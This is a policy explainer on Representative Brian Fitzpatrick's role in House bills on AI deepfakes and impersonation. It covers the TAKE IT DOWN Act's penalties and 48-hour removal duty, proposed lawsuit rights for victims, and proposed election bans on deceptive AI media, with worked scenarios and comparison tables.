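# Brian Fitzpatrick's House bills on AI deepfakes and digital impersonation

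## Which bills Fitzpatrick signed, and what a signature means

Brian Fitzpatrick is a Republican US representative from Pennsylvania whose district covers Bucks County, north of Philadelphia. He was an FBI agent before he entered Congress in January 2017, and for part of his FBI career he led the bureau's program on campaign finance and election crimes. He sits on the House Intelligence Committee and co-chairs the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House members from both parties that endorses bipartisan bills. In November 2026 he lost his seat to the Democrat Bob Harvie, 53% to 47%, so he leaves the House on 3 January 2027.

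Fitzpatrick has put his name to several bills on deepfakes and other uses of AI to mislead people. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Some bills deal with sexual images, some with elections, and one with phone calls and text messages.

He has also spoken about AI risk in general. On *Face the Nation* on 29 November 2026, he said "there absolutely has to be guardrails" on an international scale and urged Congress to work toward a global solution, CBS News reported in *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026). He compared AI risk to climate change as a problem that no country can handle alone, according to WHP 580's *Fitzpatrick Calls For Global AI Guardrails* (2026).

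### Sponsors, cosponsors and committees

Every House bill has one sponsor, the member who introduces it and whose name comes first on it. The sponsor files the text with a short statement of the constitutional power behind it. Other members can sign on as cosponsors until the last committee handling the bill has reported it back to the House. Those who sign on the day of introduction are original cosponsors, and the printed bill names them in its opening lines, after the words "for himself" or "for herself". Those who sign afterwards are listed with a later date beside their names.

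A member who signs a bill as a cosponsor need not have drafted any of it and has no duty to argue for it, or even to vote for it. Some cosponsors do much more, and congressional offices informally call those who help write or promote a bill "co-leads". Congress.gov, the official database of legislation, doesn't list co-leads, so usually the only evidence that someone was one comes from press releases that members write about themselves.

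After a bill is introduced, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subject. Most bills stop there. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether the committee will hold a hearing or a vote, and a handful of cosponsors cannot make a chair act. (A majority of the whole House can pull a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures. Fitzpatrick tried this in March 2024 for a bill on aid to Ukraine.) If the committee votes in favor, it "orders the bill reported", and the bill goes on a calendar, the list of bills waiting for debate by the full House.

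The Senate has to pass the same text before a bill can go to the president. To save time, members often introduce a companion bill, a matching or nearly matching bill in the other chamber. The match can be loose. GovInfo (2024), the federal government's document site, has a status record for H.R. 8353, one of Fitzpatrick's election bills. In that record, the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, classes the bill's Senate counterpart as "identical". The record for another of his election bills, H.R. 5272, lists the Senate counterpart only as "related" (GovInfo, 2025).

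A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it expires, however far it got. To revive it, supporters have to introduce it again in the new Congress, under a new number, and collect signatures again. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027.

The AI Ads Act, a bill on fraudulent AI content in campaigns, has already expired once. The timeline in Congress Docket's *AI Ads Act* shows that it was introduced in the House on 17 September 2024, less than four months before the 118th Congress ended, and never got past referral to committee. AGORA's *AI Ads Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, now labels it "defunct". On 30 July 2026 Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with the same name and an identical official title. The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026) names only Khanna, so Fitzpatrick,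 who had helped to launch the first version, was not an original cosponsor of the second. The new bill, H.R. 9985, was referred to the same committee.

### The bills

The table covers six bills from the two most recent Congresses. "R" and "D" stand for Republican and Democrat.

| Bill | Title | Introduced | Sponsor | Fitzpatrick's role and signing date | House committee | Latest recorded action |
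|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8353 (118th) | Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | 10 May 2024 | Chrissy Houlahan (D-PA) | Original cosponsor, 10 May 2024 | House Administration | Referral, 10 May 2024; expired |
| H.R. 9639 (118th) | AI Ads Act | 17 September 2024 | Adam Schiff (D-CA) comes first in the announcement | One of four members in the announcement | House Administration | Referral, 17 September 2024; expired |
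| H.R. 633 (119th) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 22 January 2025 | Maria Elvira Salazar (R-FL) | Later cosponsor, 24 March 2025 | Energy and Commerce | Union Calendar, 28 April 2025; the Senate companion became law on 19 May 2025 |
| H.R. 1027 (119th) | QUIET Act | 5 February 2025 | Eric Sorensen (D-IL) | Cosponsor; lists give no date | Energy and Commerce | Subcommittee hearing |
| H.R. 1941 (119th) | Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act | 6 March 2025 | Joe Morelle (D-NY) | Later cosponsor; list gives no date | Judiciary | Referral, 6 March 2025 |
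| H.R. 5272 (119th) | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | 10 September 2025 | Julie Johnson (D-TX) | Original cosponsor, 10 September 2025 | House Administration | Referral, 10 September 2025 |

The evidence is better for H.R. 8353 and H.R. 5272, whose GovInfo records list every cosponsor with a date, than for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes the publication of intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them. GovInfo's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes On Websites* (2025) lists Fitzpatrick among that Act's "additional sponsors", but the date of his signature comes from the copy of the cosponsor list in PolicyRisk's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

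The rows for H.R. 1941, the QUIET Act and the AI Ads Act have no signing date. The official text of H.R. 1941 from U.S. Congress (2025) names only Morelle and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, at introduction, but BillTrack50's sponsor list includes Fitzpatrick, so he must have joined later. We Vote Project's *QUIET Act* also lists him as a cosponsor of that bill, which covers AI in robocalls and robotexts, but does not separate original cosponsors from later ones.

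The AI Ads Act row has the weakest evidence, a press release from Lori Chavez-DeRemer, then a Republican member from Oregon, preserved in Right Now Oregon's *Chavez-DeRemer, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bipartisan Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Campaign Ads* (2024). According to the release, she joined Schiff, Fitzpatrick and the Washington Democrat Derek Kilmer to introduce the bill. This is good evidence that Fitzpatrick backed the bill from the start but poor evidence of who sponsored it, because offices order the names in a press release as they like.

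### What his name on a bill amounts to

Fitzpatrick's press release on H.R. 8353 makes the bill look like his, which doesn't match the record. The bill would have had the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that advises election officials, write voluntary guidelines on AI. The release from his office lists him first among four members announcing "their new legislation", ahead of Houlahan, and quotes him as "proud to lead" it.

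Houlahan sponsored U.S. Congress' *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024). Its opening lines read "Ms. Houlahan (for herself, Mr. Fitzpatrick," and then list five more names. Houlahan also filed the statement of constitutional authority, which is the sponsor's job.

Still, the word "lead" had some basis. Fitzpatrick's name comes directly after Houlahan's in a list that is not alphabetical, and he was one of two Republicans on the bill, with Doug Lamborn of Colorado. The five members who signed between June and September 2024 were all Democrats. In a House with a Republican majority, a Democrat's bill needs a Republican to vouch for it, and Fitzpatrick seems to have done that. It is fair to call him a co-lead, but not to call the bill his.

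Fitzpatrick's role in H.R. 5272, which would ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, looks similar. He is again the first cosponsor on the official list, this time alongside Houlahan and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, so the bill had two members from each party on its first day. Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, was the only other member who had signed by April 2026.

Fitzpatrick was not, however, one of the five original cosponsors when Salazar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He signed two months later, the thirtieth of 41 cosponsors, 30 of whom were Republicans. By then the bill had little need of another Republican cosponsor, and fifteen days later the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 49 to 1 to report it, according to the history in Plural's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

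The cosponsor list may understate Fitzpatrick's part in this bill, though. He co-chairs the Problem Solvers Caucus, which endorsed the bill after Salazar and the Michigan Democrat Debbie Dingell brought it to the group. It is hard to judge how much the endorsement influenced anyone, since the first lady, Melania Trump, also advocated for the bill.

Fitzpatrick had signed Salazar's bill, H.R. 633, but the House passed the Senate's text, S. 146, and left H.R. 633 on the calendar. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* calls Salazar's bill the "House companion". President Trump signed the act into law on 19 May 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In substance, Fitzpatrick can fairly count the act as a success for a proposal he backed, though he came to it late and did not write it.

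The bills in the table are other members' bills that Fitzpatrick supported, and most are Democrats' bills. Four of the five sponsors identified in official texts and sponsor lists are Democrats, and Schiff would be a fifth. Fitzpatrick works this way on most subjects. By one count, he cosponsored 1,333 bills in the 117th Congress, which began in 2021. That was the second-highest number in the House, and members outside his party had introduced about 80% of those bills.

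Fitzpatrick cosponsors too many bills to have worked closely on each. LegiPlex's *Brian Fitzpatrick 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists fourteen bills, including the QUIET Act, that other members introduced on 5 and 6 February 2025 and that he cosponsored. The others cover subjects such as spent nuclear fuel, college tuition and visas for Czech traders. On 6 February he also introduced his own bill, the Protect Our Letter Carriers Act, so he does sponsor legislation when a subject is a priority for him.

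For that reason, when and how a member signed a bill is more informative than the signature itself. An original cosponsor who is listed first and puts out a press release has probably done some of the work on the bill. H.R. 8353 fits that description best. Fitzpatrick signed H.R. 5272 early and is first on its list, while the AI Ads Act had a joint announcement. For the QUIET Act and Morelle's bill, there is only his name on a list, which shows little more than that he approved of the idea.

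Committee assignments help explain why so little has moved. All three election bills went to House Administration, and none has a recorded action after referral. The Senate companion to H.R. 8353 got further, reaching the Senate calendar by 15 May 2024, five days after Houlahan introduced the House version. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the companion in March 2024 with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Klobuchar chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections. Houlahan was in the House minority and held no comparable position, and Fitzpatrick's signature could not make up for that.

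Energy and Commerce has been more active. It reported the TAKE IT DOWN Act and included the QUIET Act in a communications subcommittee hearing on robocalls. *Sorensen's Bipartisan Bill to Fight Robocall Scams Clears Key Step*, from the Office of Rep. Eric Sorensen, presents the hearing as progress. Most bills don't get that far, but a hearing doesn't include a vote on the bill.

The QUIET Act, Morelle's bill and H.R. 5272 will lapse in a few weeks, on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first. Fitzpatrick's term ends the same day, so sponsors who reintroduce the bills in the 120th Congress will have to find another Republican to sign.

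## Penalties, removal duties and lawsuits over intimate deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 146), the only one of these bills to become law, makes it a federal crime to publish nude or sexual images of a person, real or AI-made, without that person's consent. It also requires websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The Act does not give victims a right to sue, but Joe Morelle's Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which Fitzpatrick also signed on to, would do so.

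### The crime of publishing

The full text of S. 146 appears in the *Congressional Record* for 28 April 2025, next to the House debate. The Act makes it an offense to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person online. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image that is made or altered by AI or other technical means and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. This definition excludes cartoons and crude collages.

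When the victim is an adult, prosecutors have to prove several things besides the publishing itself:

- The victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.
- For a real image, the publisher knew or should have known that the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained it. For a forgery, the victim did not consent to publication.

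The last element differs because a fake has no private occasion behind it, so there is no expectation of privacy to ask about.

When the victim is under 18, the test is shorter and is the same for real and fake images. The publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm, and harm alone isn't enough. If someone posts a fake nude "as a joke" and it causes serious distress, that distress satisfies the harm element when the victim is 18, but when the victim is 17, prosecutors must prove one of the listed purposes. A jury might well infer an intent to humiliate from the post itself.

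The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor, whether the image is real or fake. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximums. Threatening to publish a fake carries a maximum of 18 months when the victim is an adult and 30 months when the victim is a minor. A court must also order anyone convicted of publishing to pay restitution and forfeit any proceeds.

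The Act exempts police work, medical and legal uses, good-faith reports of abuse and people who publish images of themselves. It also does not cover anything that already counts as child pornography under older federal statutes, which carry heavier sentences.

The Act does not criminalize making a fake and keeping it. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who managed the House debate, seems to have missed this. He described a teacher in his district who had used AI to make explicit images from students' yearbook photos, and said the bill would have criminalized the teacher's actions "in full". He said the teacher possessed images but did not mention publication, and the new offenses would have applied only if the teacher had published the images or threatened to.

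### How removal works

The removal duty applies to "covered platforms", meaning websites, online services and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, such as social networks and video-sharing sites. It also applies to any site that publishes nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of its business, even if the owner picks every image. Broadband providers and email are exempt. Sites that mostly offer material chosen by their operators, with a secondary comment section, are also exempt, which would include most newspaper sites.

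Each platform must have a process for requests and explain it in plain language where users can easily find it. The person shown, or someone authorized to act for that person, then sends a written request containing:

1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent, with any relevant details;
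4. contact information.

After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped or recolored version is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately. A request binds only the platform that receives it, so a victim whose image has spread to several platforms has to file a request with each one.

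The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, handles enforcement. A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC can normally pursue only businesses, but here Congress let it pursue nonprofits too.

### Passage and Fitzpatrick's statement

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Senate bill in June 2024 and worked on it with Amy Klobuchar. Cruz was responding to a case in Aledo, Texas, where a student had posted manipulated nude pictures of classmates on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for months, until Cruz contacted the company and it removed them within an hour. The 48-hour rule is an attempt to get similarly quick removals for victims who don't have a senator's help.

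Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked quick passage of the bill in September 2024, then became a cosponsor after Cruz agreed to amendments, including one on which sites the removal duty covers. The Senate passed it that December. House leaders put it into a year-end spending package, then removed it, so it expired with the 118th Congress. Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 13 February. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and needs a two-thirds majority.

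Fitzpatrick commented on the bill in a press release from the Problem Solvers Caucus but did not speak in the debate. He called it a "commonsense, essential measure" and said it set a clear standard that "victims have the right to have these exploitative images removed". He didn't discuss how platforms should tell a genuine removal request from a false one.

None of the six members who spoke on the floor did either, and all of them supported the bill. Salazar, the House sponsor, told technology companies that they would be "as guilty and as responsible as the predators" if they missed the deadline. That was rhetoric, since the Act sets prison terms for people who publish the images and civil penalties for platforms that fail to remove them.

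### Enforcement since May 2026

The criminal provisions applied as soon as the Act became law. The first person convicted, in April 2026, was an Ohio man who had used AI to make sexual images of adults and children in his neighborhood. By September he had been sentenced to 15 years. The Act's maximum is three years per offense, so other charges probably account for most of the sentence.

Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) began enforcing it and opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of the deadline.

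Days later the FTC sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC complained that the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The Act does not ban nudify tools, and a company could answer this complaint by adding a request form and honoring the requests. The FTC also stated in its letter template that the warning was not a formal determination that the recipient had broken the law.

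In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains that had published sexual deepfakes of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act so far. In September it was still inviting complaints from people whose removal requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours, in its guide *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

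### The dispute over removal on request

Civil liberties and press groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objected to the removal duty before the House vote. They supported action against nonconsensual images but worried that people would use the process to remove lawful material and that platforms would comply.

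The text supports them. The criminal part has exceptions for matters of public concern, legal proceedings and medical uses, but the removal part has none of these. A removal request only has to concern an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. A news photo of a naked protester could therefore be lawful to publish and still be open to a removal request.

The Act also gives platforms an incentive to remove images. A platform risks a penalty of $53,088 if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act shields it from liability if it wrongly removes one in good faith, based on facts that make the image look unlawful. With two days to decide and thousands of requests to review, a cautious company will remove most of what people report.

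Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, someone whose post is removed has little recourse. US copyright law has a similar system of removal on request, but it lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice asking for it to be restored. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no counter-notice process and no specific penalty for a false request.

Critics also feared that providers would weaken the encryption of private messages to comply. The definition of a covered platform includes forums for "messages" and exempts email but not encrypted chat, where the provider cannot see what users send.

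The supporters' main reply, in the Problem Solvers Caucus release, was that the bill is "narrowly tailored to criminalize knowingly publishing" such images while protecting lawful speech. That is a fair defense of the criminal provision, but it doesn't answer objections to the removal process. The bill's text provides a better reply, because a removal request needs a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement, and the FTC can punish only a failure to comply "reasonably". Those terms should let a platform reject an obviously bogus request, but they help less with a plausible false one, which takes time to check. Speed matters a great deal to victims, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat who helped lead the bill, told the House that platforms should act even faster than the 48-hour limit.

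After Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, feared that platforms friendly to the administration might ignore genuine reports while other platforms were overwhelmed by false ones.

Evidence from 2026 does little to settle these questions. The FTC's complaint site takes reports of platforms that failed to remove an image or have no process for requesting removal. It was not set up for people whose lawful posts were removed, so its complaints would not show whether wrongful removals are rare or common. The Act also does not require platforms to publish figures on removal requests or mistakes. Judging by the Act's text alone, the critics are right about the incentives, but how much harm has followed is unknown. A penalty for knowingly false requests would address part of their objection without slowing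 other removals.

### Two bills that would let victims sue

Morelle's bill, H.R. 1941, the *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would rely on private lawsuits as well as prosecutors. The person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue whoever disclosed it, but would have to prove that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded whether there was. A parent or guardian could sue for a minor, and an estate for someone who has died. Consent would count only if the person had signed a plain-language agreement describing the image. Labeling the image as fake would not be a defense.

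A successful plaintiff could recover whatever the defendant earned from the image, plus either actual losses or a flat $150,000. The flat sum is useful because it is hard to put a dollar amount on humiliation. The court could add punitive damages and legal costs, order the defendant to stop showing the image, protect the identity of a plaintiff who uses a pseudonym, and hold proceedings in private.

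H.R. 1941 would also create a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to ten if the image could be expected to facilitate violence or affect an election or other government proceeding. The offense overlaps with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law two months after Morelle introduced his bill. H.R. 1941 defines "consent" for the criminal section but never uses the term in the offense, so someone who disclosed a sexual deepfake to "annoy" the person shown could be guilty even if that person had agreed to its release.

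Fitzpatrick is one of three Republicans among the twelve names that BillTrack50 lists on the bill, with Kean and Nick Langworthy of New York.

The DEFIANCE Act covers much of the same ground and has gone further. A federal law of 2022 already lets people sue over real intimate images, and U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would extend it to fakes. The main differences are these:

| | H.R. 1941 | DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) |
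|---|---|---|
| Whom the victim could sue | Anyone who disclosed the fake | Anyone who made it, disclosed it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to disclose it |
| Fixed damages | $150,000 | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment |
| Privacy for the plaintiff | Pseudonym and private proceedings | Pseudonym, redacted or sealed filings, and images kept in the court's custody |
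| Time limit | None stated | 10 years from discovery or from the victim's 18th birthday, whichever is later |
| New crime | Yes | No |

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026. According to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the House has since held it "at the desk", which means it has not gone to a committee. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* reports that the bill was still stalled on 17 November, when Hilton came to the Capitol to ask for a vote.

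Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who sponsors the House version, blames the delay on her name being on the bill, DeFrank (2026) reports in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*. That may be part of the reason, but Morelle's bill has stalled without her name on it, and six of the eleven original cosponsors of Ocasio-Cortez's bill are Republicans.

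U.S. Congress' *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2025) does not list Fitzpatrick among those eleven, and his position on the bill is not established. Not signing on the first day does not mean he opposes it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which tracks congressional members' statements on the bill, had found a stated position for only 8 of 533 members by 2 December 2026.

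Allowing lawsuits against individuals has drawn less opposition than requiring platforms to remove content on request. According to Semblen, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a critic of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, endorsed an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act because it would have little effect on valuable speech. The only critic Semblen lists is Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who warned in 2024 that platforms trying to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The version the Senate passed in 2026 makes that unlikely because it applies only to people who act knowingly and leaves other federal law in place, including Section 230, which protects platforms from most suits over what their users post.

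### One image under the law and both bills

Suppose a 16-year-old boy runs a classmate's photo through a nudify app and posts the result on a social network. She is 16 too.

A juvenile who publishes an intimate deepfake of another minor to humiliate or harass the victim, or for a sexual purpose, commits a federal crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, though federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles and might leave the case to the state. If the image shows the victim in a sexual act, the child pornography statutes apply instead.

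Meanwhile, she or a parent can send the network a removal request. The network then has 48 hours to remove the image and any known identical copies. If it does nothing, she can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives her no way to sue the network or the boy.

If a man shared an intimate deepfake of a girl, H.R. 1941 would let her parents sue him for $150,000 without proving a financial loss, and she could stay anonymous. A friend who asked him for the picture and kept it would owe her nothing.

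Under the DEFIANCE Act she could sue that friend as well. She could also sue the boy if he had made the image but never posted it, provided he knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented and was likely to be harmed. If the image was part of a campaign of harassment, the fixed damages would rise to $250,000. She would have until her 28th birthday to file, so she could finish school first. Collecting the money from a teenager would be difficult.

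If he had posted from an anonymous account, prosecution and both kinds of lawsuit would have to wait until someone identified him. She could request removal before then, because the request does not require her to know who posted the image.

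## Limits on AI fakes in federal elections

Federal law already forbids some impersonation of candidates, regardless of technology, but it leaves a wide gap. A group with no tie to a campaign can air a fake of a candidate's voice as long as it doesn't pose as the candidate to raise money. Fitzpatrick backed two bills that would narrow this gap. The AI Ads Act would widen the existing ban on impersonation, and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 5272) would add a new ban on deceptive AI media. He also backed H.R. 8353, which would only have offered advice to election offices.

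### What the law forbids now

Section 322 of the Federal Election Campaign Act deals with "fraudulent misrepresentation", which means falsely speaking or raising money in the name of a candidate or party. It contains two bans:

- Candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, may not pose as speaking for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party.
- Nobody at all may pose as speaking for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

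In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the Act, for a regulation confirming that section 322 applies to deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 public comments. In one of them, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech urged the agency to deny the petition, arguing that such a rule would overreach.

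The FEC voted on 19 September 2024 not to write a regulation, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It instead issued an interpretive rule by a vote of 5 to 1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* from the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. That rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls section 322 "technology neutral". A cloned voice is treated like a forged signature or a doctored photo, and the legal question is whether someone fraudulently claims to act for a candidate or party. The interpretive rule does not bind the FEC or anyone else.

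Two FEC commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, defended the interpretive rule as bipartisan and timely in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, but called it only "a small piece of the puzzle". Public Citizen had already attacked the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, accusing the agency of preparing to "punt" on a simple request.

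Public Citizen got the confirmation it wanted, though in a weak form, that AI fakes can violate section 322. But no regulation could have closed the larger gap, because Congress applied the ban on damaging impersonation only to candidates and their staff, and the FEC can't extend it to other people.

### The AI Ads Act

Fitzpatrick and his three colleagues announced the AI Ads Act two days before the FEC's vote. The draft text from Schiff's office would make three changes to section 322.

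The bill would add to both bans the words "including through the use of content generated in whole or in part" with AI. The FEC already reads section 322 to cover such content, so the addition would change less than the bill's name suggests, but it would stop future commissioners from reversing that reading.

A more important clause would delete the words that apply the ban on damaging impersonation only to candidates and their staff. The ban would then also apply to parties, private individuals and super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The same part of the bill would ban impersonation of any political committee or organization, "real or fictitious". Section 322 now covers someone who poses as a candidate or party, but it may not cover a swindler who invents a political committee.

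The bill would also remove the requirement that the impersonation concern a "damaging" matter. Under current law, a House candidate who circulates a fake recording of a popular senator endorsing him could argue that it isn't damaging because it does the senator no harm, but that argument wouldn't help him under the bill.

Fitzpatrick argued that the bill was needed because the FEC "does not have the teeth, the regulatory authority, to protect the election" (Merica 2024, *Bipartisan group of lawmakers convinced AI legislation to break through Congressional deadlock*). He was right about outside groups. Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist who helped write the bill, said that the law on misrepresentation applied only to candidates. The fundraising ban is an exception, since it applies to everyone. The bill would let the FEC pursue more people, but it would not strengthen the agency's enforcement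 tools, since it contains no new penalties, deadlines or investigative powers.

Fitzpatrick and Schiff told Merica that the bill would probably not pass that year, and it did not. They had expected little opposition, however, and had hoped to attach it to a bill that Congress had to pass before the session ended.

Schiff, by then a senator, and Ro Khanna revived the bill in July 2026 as S. 5135 and H.R. 9985. The new Senate text makes the same three changes. According to Schiff's office, in *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), the changes would write bipartisan FEC recommendations into law. Public Citizen, Common Cause and three other advocacy groups endorsed the bill.

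Tani (2026), in *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, traced Schiff's renewed interest partly to the Los Angeles mayoral race, in which the Republican Spencer Pratt relied on a large number of AI-generated video ads. The AI Ads Act would not have applied to those ads because the Federal Election Campaign Act covers only candidates for federal office.

Khanna's bill had no cosponsors in late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9985*, and there is no sign that Fitzpatrick has joined it since. Two Democrats backed the 2026 launch, compared with two Democrats and two Republicans in 2024.

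### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

H.R. 5272 would ban a type of content, regardless of who the speaker claims to be. It revives H.R. 8384. The Congressional Record Index's *Advertising* (2024) dates that earlier bill to 14 May 2024 and describes it in almost the same words as H.R. 5272's official title. The related Senate bill, S. 1213, went to the Rules Committee in March 2025, and GovInfo listed no further action on it a year later.

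The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) defines deceptive media in two parts. First, AI must have produced or altered the image, sound or video so that it appears authentic. Second, a reasonable person must either get a "fundamentally different understanding" from it than from the original, or believe that someone did or said something they did not. Cleaning up background noise would therefore be allowed. The court must also consider where the item appeared, so a clip on a well-known comedy account might be allowed when the same clip in a television ad would not.

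A person or group would break the ban by knowingly distributing such media with the intent to influence an election or raise money. On the most natural reading, someone who shares a fake believing it is real has not done so "knowingly". But intent to influence an election is enough, even without intent to deceive, and almost everyone who posts about a candidate in the weeks before an election has that intent. The ban would apply all year round.

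The bill covers fakes of federal candidates, and fakes of other people in communications that promote or attack a candidate. A fake endorsement from a pop star could therefore be illegal, but the star could not sue under the bill because only candidates can.

There are three exceptions:

- Broadcasters and streaming services may show a fake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in doubt.
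- Newspapers, magazines and online publications that regularly carry news may publish a fake if they state clearly that it does not accurately represent the candidate.
- Satire and parody are exempt, and need no label.

A candidate who appears in the fake, or is its subject, could ask a court to stop its distribution, and the court would have to give the case priority. The candidate could also seek damages. The court could award legal fees to whichever side won, which should discourage weak claims. In a separate defamation case, a violation would count as "defamation per se", meaning the law presumes harm to the victim's reputation.

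The candidate must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", which means showing that the claim is highly probable. This standard is higher than in most civil cases, where a plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

That standard is hard to meet in a case that has to move within days. A candidate can easily testify that she never said the words, but she must also prove that AI produced them, which may take a forensic expert. Tani doubts that lawmakers can keep separating AI-made content from human work as AI tools spread through ordinary editing software. That doubt matters more for H.R. 5272 than for the AI Ads Act, which would ban fraudulent impersonation with or without AI.

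### An outside group clones a candidate's voice

Ten days before a House election, a super PAC airs a television ad in which a candidate appears to promise cuts to Social Security. The voice is an AI clone, and she never made that promise. The ad doesn't ask for donations, and it ends by naming the super PAC as its sponsor.

Under current law, the FEC cannot act against the ad. The super PAC is not a candidate or a candidate's agent, so the ban on damaging impersonation does not apply to it, and the fundraising ban does not apply because the ad raises no money. The candidate could sue for defamation under state law, but she would be unlikely to get a result before the election.

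The AI Ads Act would extend section 322 to the super PAC, but the FEC would still have to find that the group fraudulently presented itself as speaking for the candidate. The super PAC would point to its own name at the end of the ad, and the candidate would answer that viewers heard her voice and believed it. Either view is defensible under the bill's text. Even if the FEC agreed with her, its enforcement cases often take many months, and the bill gives her no right to sue for damages.

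H.R. 5272 fits these facts much better. The group knew what it was airing and meant to influence the election, and a reasonable viewer would think the voice was hers. She could go straight to court for an order taking the ad off the air. Naming the sponsor would not be a defense.

Small changes to the ad produce different results:

| The super PAC's ad | Current law | AI Ads Act | H.R. 5272 |
|---|---|---|---|
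| Cloned voice, sponsor named, no request for money | Allowed | Unclear | Banned |
| Cloned voice, made to look like the candidate's own ad | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| The same, with a request for donations | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Human impersonator, made to look like the candidate's own ad | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Cloned voice in an obvious parody | Allowed | Probably allowed, but no stated exception | Allowed |

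"Allowed" here means only that the federal rule in that column does not forbid the ad.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, and that protection covers many deliberate lies. Federal judges ruled against state election deepfake laws in California in 2025 and in Hawaii and Montana in 2026.

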